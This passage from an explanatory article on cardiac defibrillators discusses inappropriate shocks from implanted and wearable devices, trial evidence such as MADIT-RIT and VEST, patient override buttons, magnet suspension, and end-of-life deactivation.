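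A later analysis of DANISH found fewer deaths with the device among patients aged 70 or younger and no benefit in older ones. This makes sense, because older patients are more likely to die of something that a shock cannot treat. But such subgroup results are often unreliable. SCD-HeFT, for example, found a benefit only in patients with milder symptoms, and other trials have not consistently found this pattern.

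The evidence for people who have already survived an arrest in fibrillation is older but stronger, since their risk of another is high and AVID tested the device in them directly. Among people who have never had an arrest, the evidence is now least certain for those with a past heart attack and a low ejection fraction, because MADIT II enrolled its patients before several of today's drugs existed. The European PROFID EHRA trial, designed for about 3,600 such patients, is testing whether drug treatment alone is nearly as safe as drug treatment plus a defibrillator.

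Lown's technical predictions were mostly wrong, but his question about who needs a defibrillator is still relevant. The ejection fraction is a crude guide, since many people with a low one never have a dangerous rhythm and many who die suddenly had a fairly normal one. People who receive a device they don't need still risk infection, broken leads and shocks given in error.

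## Shocks given in error, and how a person can stop an automatic shock

An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart for years, usually from the electrical signal of its lead alone, the lead being the wire that connects it to the heart. Its basic rule is to act when enough consecutive intervals between beats are shorter than a limit a doctor has set. If the limit is 170 beats a minute, for example, the device counts intervals under 353 milliseconds.

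### How the count goes wrong

Atrial fibrillation, the most common cause of inappropriate shocks, can drive the lower chambers at 180 beats a minute or more. The device counts the beats correctly, but the problem is in the upper chambers and the heart is still pumping. In the MADIT II trial, atrial fibrillation and similar rhythms caused more than 80% of inappropriate shocks, according to *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction*. Modern devices also compare the shape and regularity of the beats, which identifies many of these cases.

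A device can also count each beat twice. If it counts the T wave as a second beat, a heart beating 90 times a minute appears to be beating 180 times. Devices with a lead outside the heart sometimes make the same mistake with the P wave, the small signal from the upper chambers.

A broken lead produces bursts of electrical noise, which the device may classify as fibrillation. It can then shock a healthy rhythm repeatedly, because the shocks don't repair the lead. In 2007 Medtronic stopped selling the Sprint Fidelis lead, which doctors had implanted in about 268,000 people, after fractures that may have contributed to five deaths. Newer software detects intervals between signals that are too short for any heart to produce and warns the clinic.

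The patient is usually awake for an inappropriate shock and gets no warning. *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* describes the experience as often traumatic and reports that patients in MADIT II who had an inappropriate shock were twice as likely to die as those who had none. The shock may be part of the cause, since it can temporarily weaken the heart muscle or set off a new arrhythmia. But atrial fibrillation, which can trigger these shocks, is itself a sign of a sicker heart. Kleemann and colleagues, cited in the same review, found a worse outlook after repeated shocks for atrial fibrillation but not after shocks caused by a faulty lead, which suggests that the current doesn't do most of the damage.

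### How often it happens

The early devices gave inappropriate shocks to a large share of patients. Gabry, Brodman and colleagues (1987), in *Automatic implantable cardioverter-defibrillator*, followed 22 patients for an average of 19.6 months, and 9 had spurious shocks. The true number is uncertain because, as in the Stanford series, the devices kept no heart trace.

*Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* gives later rates for leads inside the heart and for the subcutaneous defibrillator, which lies entirely under the skin. The newest type of defibrillator has a lead behind the breastbone, outside the heart and the veins. *A Contemporary Review of Subcutaneous and Extravascular Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* reports the three-year result of its main trial, published in 2025. *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator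 Through 1 Year* (Boersma, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports on its use in ordinary practice.

| Position of the lead | Study | Patients with an inappropriate shock |
|---|---|---|
| On or in the heart, early device | Gabry and colleagues, 22 patients | 41% over about 20 months |
| In the heart | Series of 1,544 patients, begun in 1996 | 18% within 5 years |
| In the heart | MADIT II, 719 patients | 13% within 2 years |
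| In the heart, modern settings | Several trials cited by Boersma and colleagues | About 2.5–5% within 1 year |
| Under the skin | EFFORTLESS | 8.7% within 1 year, 16.9% within 5 |
| Under the skin, latest model | UNTOUCHED | 2.4% within 1 year |
| Behind the breastbone | Main trial, 316 patients | 9.8% within 1 year, 17.5% within 3 |
| Behind the breastbone, revised software | Boersma and colleagues, 706 patients | 7.1% within 1 year |

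The follow-up periods differ, so only the one-year figures are directly comparable. They show that moving the lead out of the heart has made the device somewhat less accurate. In Boersma and colleagues' registry, patients were slightly more likely to get an inappropriate shock in the first year (7.1%) than an appropriate one (5.9%). Of the 74 episodes shocked in error, 30 were caused by signals from outside the heart, 23 by P waves and 19 by fast rhythms of the upper chambers.

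The device also benefits patients by avoiding a lead in a vein or inside the heart. A lead in a vein can carry infection into the blood, and none of the infections in the registry spread that way. The patients were 49 years old on average, and a lead inside the heart has decades in which to fail in a younger person. Five of the researchers work for Medtronic, which makes the device, although an independent committee reviewed every treated episode.

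### MADIT-RIT: waiting longer and requiring a higher rate

Until about 2012, doctors usually programmed implanted defibrillators to treat quickly because they assumed that any delay was dangerous. The MADIT-RIT trial (Moss and colleagues, 2012) tested that assumption in 1,500 people who had never had a dangerous arrhythmia. Participants were randomly assigned to one of three settings, which differed in how long a fast rhythm had to last before the device acted.

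| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at 170–199 beats a minute | 2.5 seconds | No treatment | 60 seconds |
| Wait at 200–249 | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Wait at 250 or more | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| Had unneeded treatment | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Died | 34 (6.6%) | 16 (3.2%) | 21 (4.3%) |

Over an average follow-up of 1.4 years, the high-rate setting reduced unneeded treatment by 79% and the delayed setting by 76%, compared with the conventional group. These reductions are far too large to be due to chance. The figures include bursts of rapid pacing as well as shocks. Pacing is nearly painless, and it made up most of the unneeded treatment in the conventional group.

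The effect on deaths is less certain. After adjustment for length of follow-up, the high-rate setting cut the death rate by 55% (p = 0.01) and the delayed setting by 44% (p = 0.06). But only 71 people died in the whole trial, and the confidence interval for the high-rate setting ranges from a 15% to a 76% reduction. A summary of the trial, the American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012), calls the results hypothesis generating. It also raises the possibility that the pacing did harm, since pacing can turn a tolerable rhythm into a worse one.

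Appropriate treatment also fell, and patients were not harmed by its absence. Many ventricular tachycardias stop by themselves within seconds, so a device that acts at once treats rhythms that would have ended anyway. A device that waits still shocks a rhythm that persists. The extra wait makes very little difference in fibrillation, which usually registers above 250 beats a minute. If the chance of survival falls by 6% per minute, the Dutch rate, 1.5 extra seconds would lower it by about 0.15%.

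In ADVANCE III, doctors set some defibrillators to act when 30 of 40 heartbeat intervals were fast, and others when 18 of 24 were. The longer count reduced inappropriate shocks without increasing fainting, according to *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices treated only rhythms above 220 beats a minute. About 2% of them received inappropriate treatment each year. The researchers attributed no deaths to the setting, though they had no comparison group.

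In an editorial on MADIT-RIT, the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff urged doctors to wait for certainty rather than favour speed, as Cardiovascular Business' *AHA* reports. The device stayed fully automatic, so nobody had to approve a shock, and the improvement came from requiring more evidence before it acted. The setting does not suit everybody, however. A patient with a known tachycardia at 160 beats a minute needs a lower limit, which a doctor has to choose beforehand.

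### A vest that shocks unless the wearer objects

A wearable defibrillator also acts automatically, but it allows the patient to refuse. Doctors prescribe it for people whose risk may be temporary, for example in the weeks after a heart attack, or who are waiting for an implant. The patient wears a vest with sensing and shock electrodes, connected to a monitor with two buttons. The sequence runs as follows:

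1. The device detects a fast ventricular rhythm. The first model needed 15 to 25 seconds to identify one.
2. It vibrates against the skin, then sounds a siren.
3. A conscious patient presses both buttons and holds them down. No shock follows while the patient holds them.
4. If the patient never presses the buttons, or faints and lets go, a voice warns bystanders. The electrodes release gel to protect the skin, and the device shocks.
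5. If the rhythm continues, the device can give up to five shocks in one episode.

Doctors can set the time allowed for a response. *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators* reports that most of its patients had 60 seconds for ventricular tachycardia and all had 25 seconds for fibrillation. The longer time for tachycardia makes sense because the patient may still be awake.

The buttons spare a conscious patient both the pain of a shock and the small risk that it will cause fibrillation.

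### The evidence behind the 2001 approval

FDA approved the first wearable defibrillator, Lifecor's WCD 2000, in December 2001. The main study, which had no control group, followed 289 patients for a total of 873 patient-months. Seven of them had a cardiac arrest while wearing the device, which recognised all seven arrests and successfully treated five. The other two patients had fitted the electrodes into the vest incorrectly, so the device could not shock them. The company changed the design so that this could not happen again.

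Five successes in only seven cases were enough because the study had a modest target. The company had to show with 90% confidence that the device saved more than 25% of patients in cardiac arrest, a standard based on what ambulance services achieved. It could stop the study with a favourable result once the number of successes reached four plus a third of the number of failures. With two failures, the threshold was 4.67, so the fifth success met it.

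There were also six unneeded shocks, or 0.69% per patient-month, well below the permitted 2.3%. An unneeded shock happens only if the software misreads the rhythm for at least 25 seconds and the patient does not respond to the alarms. To estimate the chance of this in advance, the company had 80 people without heart disease wear a version that could not shock and that sounded alarms at random times. They failed to respond to 15 of 2,562 alarms, all while asleep. The software also made one lasting false detection in 275 days of wear. Multiplying the two rates predicted one unneeded shock in 128 years.

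There were actually six unneeded shocks in about 73 years, or one every 12 years, roughly ten times the predicted rate. The volunteers were healthy and expected six to ten alarms a day, while a sick patient may first hear the siren after weeks of silence. Multiplying the rates also assumes that false detections and missed alarms are independent, which is wrong if both are more likely at night. Lifecor revised the alarms and software during the last year of the study, and no unneeded shocks followed.

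### The VEST trial

VEST, by Olgin and colleagues (2018), is the only large randomised trial of the wearable defibrillator. It enrolled 2,302 people who had just had a heart attack and had an ejection fraction of 35% or less. Two thirds received the vest, and researchers followed everyone for 90 days.

| | Vest (1,524 people) | No vest (778 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden death or death from arrhythmia | 1.6% | 2.4% |
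| Death from any cause | 3.1% | 4.9% |

The trial's main outcome, shown in the first row, did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.18). The difference in all deaths was significant (p = 0.04), and the argument over VEST is largely about which result to trust. The number of shocks gives reason for caution about the difference in all deaths. At the control group's death rate, about 74 people in the vest group would have died, 26 more than the 48 who did. But only 20 people received an appropriate shock, and 14 of them were alive at 90 days, so shocks can account for at most about half of the difference. Chance may account for much of the rest.

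*The Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator* reports that participants wore the vest for an average of only 14.1 hours a day, and that only 12 of the 48 who died had it on at the time. UCSF's *Wearable defibrillator lowers sudden cardiac death only when you wear it* (2018) reports that death rates were much lower while people were wearing it. Its title overstates the evidence, because people may take the vest off when they go into hospital or become too ill to bother with it.

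Wearing the vest for more of the day may not solve the problem. *Prevention of Early Sudden Cardiac Death after Myocardial Infarction* describes 105 Austrian patients who would have qualified for VEST and wore the vest for a median of 23.5 hours a day. Three died, a rate similar to that in VEST, although three deaths are too few to support a firm conclusion.

The review *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions* (De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno, 2026) examines nine people in VEST who were wearing the vest and whose deaths were classed as arrhythmic. The vest worked as intended in all nine. It shocked four of them, who recovered a normal rhythm but died after the arrhythmia returned or the heart failed. In the other five, it recorded no rhythm that a shock could treat.

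### What wearers do with the buttons

The vest sounds its alarms far more often than it gives a shock. In two Dutch hospitals, 48 of 79 patients used the buttons to hold off a shock at least once, and one had an inappropriate shock, according to *Outpatient treatment with the wearable cardioverter defibrillator*.

*Protected risk stratification with the wearable cardioverter-defibrillator* reports on the European registry WEARIT-II-Europe, in which 22 of 781 patients pressed the buttons during 47 episodes. In 23 of those episodes, the fast rhythm came from the upper chambers of the heart, so the patients prevented unnecessary shocks. Only two patients received a shock for such a rhythm. Patients therefore stopped 23 of 25 inappropriate shocks, a much larger share than the 18 of 44 that rescuers withheld in the Dutch defibrillator recordings.

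In the other 24 episodes, the patient did have a sustained ventricular tachycardia but was awake and holding the buttons. The device shocked another 13 ventricular episodes, and each ended after one shock. In nearly two thirds of the episodes that met the vest's definition of a dangerous rhythm, then, the patient was well enough to decline treatment. De Sensi and colleagues take this as further evidence for SCD-HeFT's suggestion that an appropriate shock does not always save a life.

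Pressing the buttons is sometimes a mistake. A patient who holds off a shock during ventricular tachycardia may get worse, and the device cannot deliver the shock until the patient lets go. If a bystander presses the buttons for someone who is unconscious, the device does not deliver the shock, so makers tell patients that nobody else may touch the buttons. HMP Global Learning Network's *Updated research wearable cardioverter defibrillator vest*, an interview about a US registry of 3,569 wearers, lists bystander interference among the circumstances in which wearers died suddenly.

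The same interview covered why wearers failed to respond to the alarm. They were asleep in 26.5% of cases, physically or mentally unable to respond in 11.8%, unable to remember their training in 10.3%, and did not hear the alarm in 4.4%. Better training would help with some of these but not with deep sleep.

Inappropriate shocks are uncommon. They affected 9 people in VEST (0.6%) and 105 of 19,598 in SCD-PROTECT, a German study that De Sensi and colleagues describe as the most comprehensive recent observational evidence. These figures cover only two or three months of wear, so they cannot be compared directly with the yearly rates for implanted devices.

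### The magnet

People with an implanted defibrillator have no button to stop a shock, but a magnet held against the skin over most models suspends the detection of fast rhythms. The device still paces a slow heart. Detection normally resumes when somebody removes the magnet, although doctors can program some models to ignore it.

Emergency staff use a magnet when a broken lead or atrial fibrillation causes one shock after another. Surgeons may use one so that the current from an electric scalpel does not set the device off. In either case the patient has no automatic protection, so staff watch the heart trace and keep an external defibrillator ready.

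A nurse can suspend a defibrillator's shocks with a magnet and no special equipment, but the device responds the same way no matter who holds the magnet or why. In 2021 Greenberg and colleagues reported that an iPhone 12, which contains a ring of magnets, suspended a patient's defibrillator when they held it over his chest. Manufacturers advise keeping such phones about 15 cm away.

### Switching off shocks near the end of life

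A clinic can turn off the shocks permanently with a programmer and leave the pacing on. This matters most when a patient is dying, because failing hearts often develop the rhythms that trigger a shock. *Implantable cardioverter defibrillators at the end of life* cites a Dutch study of patients who had died with a defibrillator. Only 35% had discussed switching it off, 42% had it switched off, and 9% received shocks in their last month. *Deactivation of implantable cardioverter defibrillator in Japanese patients with end‐stage heart failure* (Nakazawa, Suzuki and colleagues, 2020) reports that 12 of 51 patients who died of worsening heart failure at a Tokyo hospital between 2010 and 2019 had the shocks turned off.

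The main professional position is that a patient may refuse the shocks at any time, just as they could have refused the implant. A 2010 consensus statement from the Heart Rhythm Society states that stopping a treatment is ethically and legally the same as never starting it, and that switching off a device is neither euthanasia nor assisted suicide. A doctor who objects need not switch off the device but should find a colleague who will.

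Some people argue that an implanted device, unlike a drug or a ventilator, becomes part of the body after years inside the patient, like a transplanted organ. Turning it off would then be closer to causing harm than to withholding treatment. The argument has some force for a pacemaker that supplies every beat, since the patient may die within minutes. It is weak for the shocks, because turning them off has no effect until an arrhythmia occurs, and a patient who then dies has died of the disease.

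The harder disagreements are about when to raise the subject and who should do it. *Operational Ethics in the Cardiovascular Intensive Care Unit* notes that patients, families and staff can find the decision painful because they associate the device with survival. Dutch guidelines suggest starting the conversation before implantation and returning to it when the battery needs replacing or the patient's health changes. That seems wise, since a person in the last days of life may be too ill to decide.

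### Starting a shock and stopping one

The arrangements differ in who has to act, what that person can know, and what happens if they do nothing.

| | Semi-automatic defibrillator | Wearable defibrillator | Implanted defibrillator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can intervene | A rescuer | The patient | A clinician with a magnet or programmer |
| Is the patient awake? | No, if the rescuer has checked properly | Yes, if they can press the buttons | Often, when the shock is inappropriate |
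| Time to act | Often about 30 seconds before the device discards its charge | Commonly 25 to 60 seconds | A few seconds, too short to stop a first shock |
| If nobody acts | No shock | A shock | A shock |
| The error this allows | A patient in fibrillation stays untreated | A sleeping or confused patient gets an unneeded shock | A conscious or dying patient gets an unneeded shock |

The buttons on a defibrillator vest work well because a wearer's ability to press them is evidence that no shock is needed. Someone who responds to a siren and holds down two buttons has blood flowing to the brain and does not need a shock at that moment. A wearer in fibrillation would be unable to do this. A rescuer's press on an AED button is much weaker evidence of the patient's condition.

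Failing to act is also less dangerous with the vest than in a rescue, where the patient may die if the rescuer freezes. A wearer who sleeps through an alarm will probably get a painful shock, but none of the six unneeded shocks in the approval study caused an injury or an arrhythmia. Asking the patient does delay treatment, which an implanted device largely avoids. At the Dutch rate, waiting 25 seconds in fibrillation lowers the chance of survival by about 2.5%.

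Automatic treatment can work against a patient near the end of life. Under a do-not-resuscitate order, hospital staff do not attempt CPR or give a shock, but the order has no effect on an implanted defibrillator, which keeps treating arrhythmias until someone reprograms it or puts a magnet on the chest over the device.
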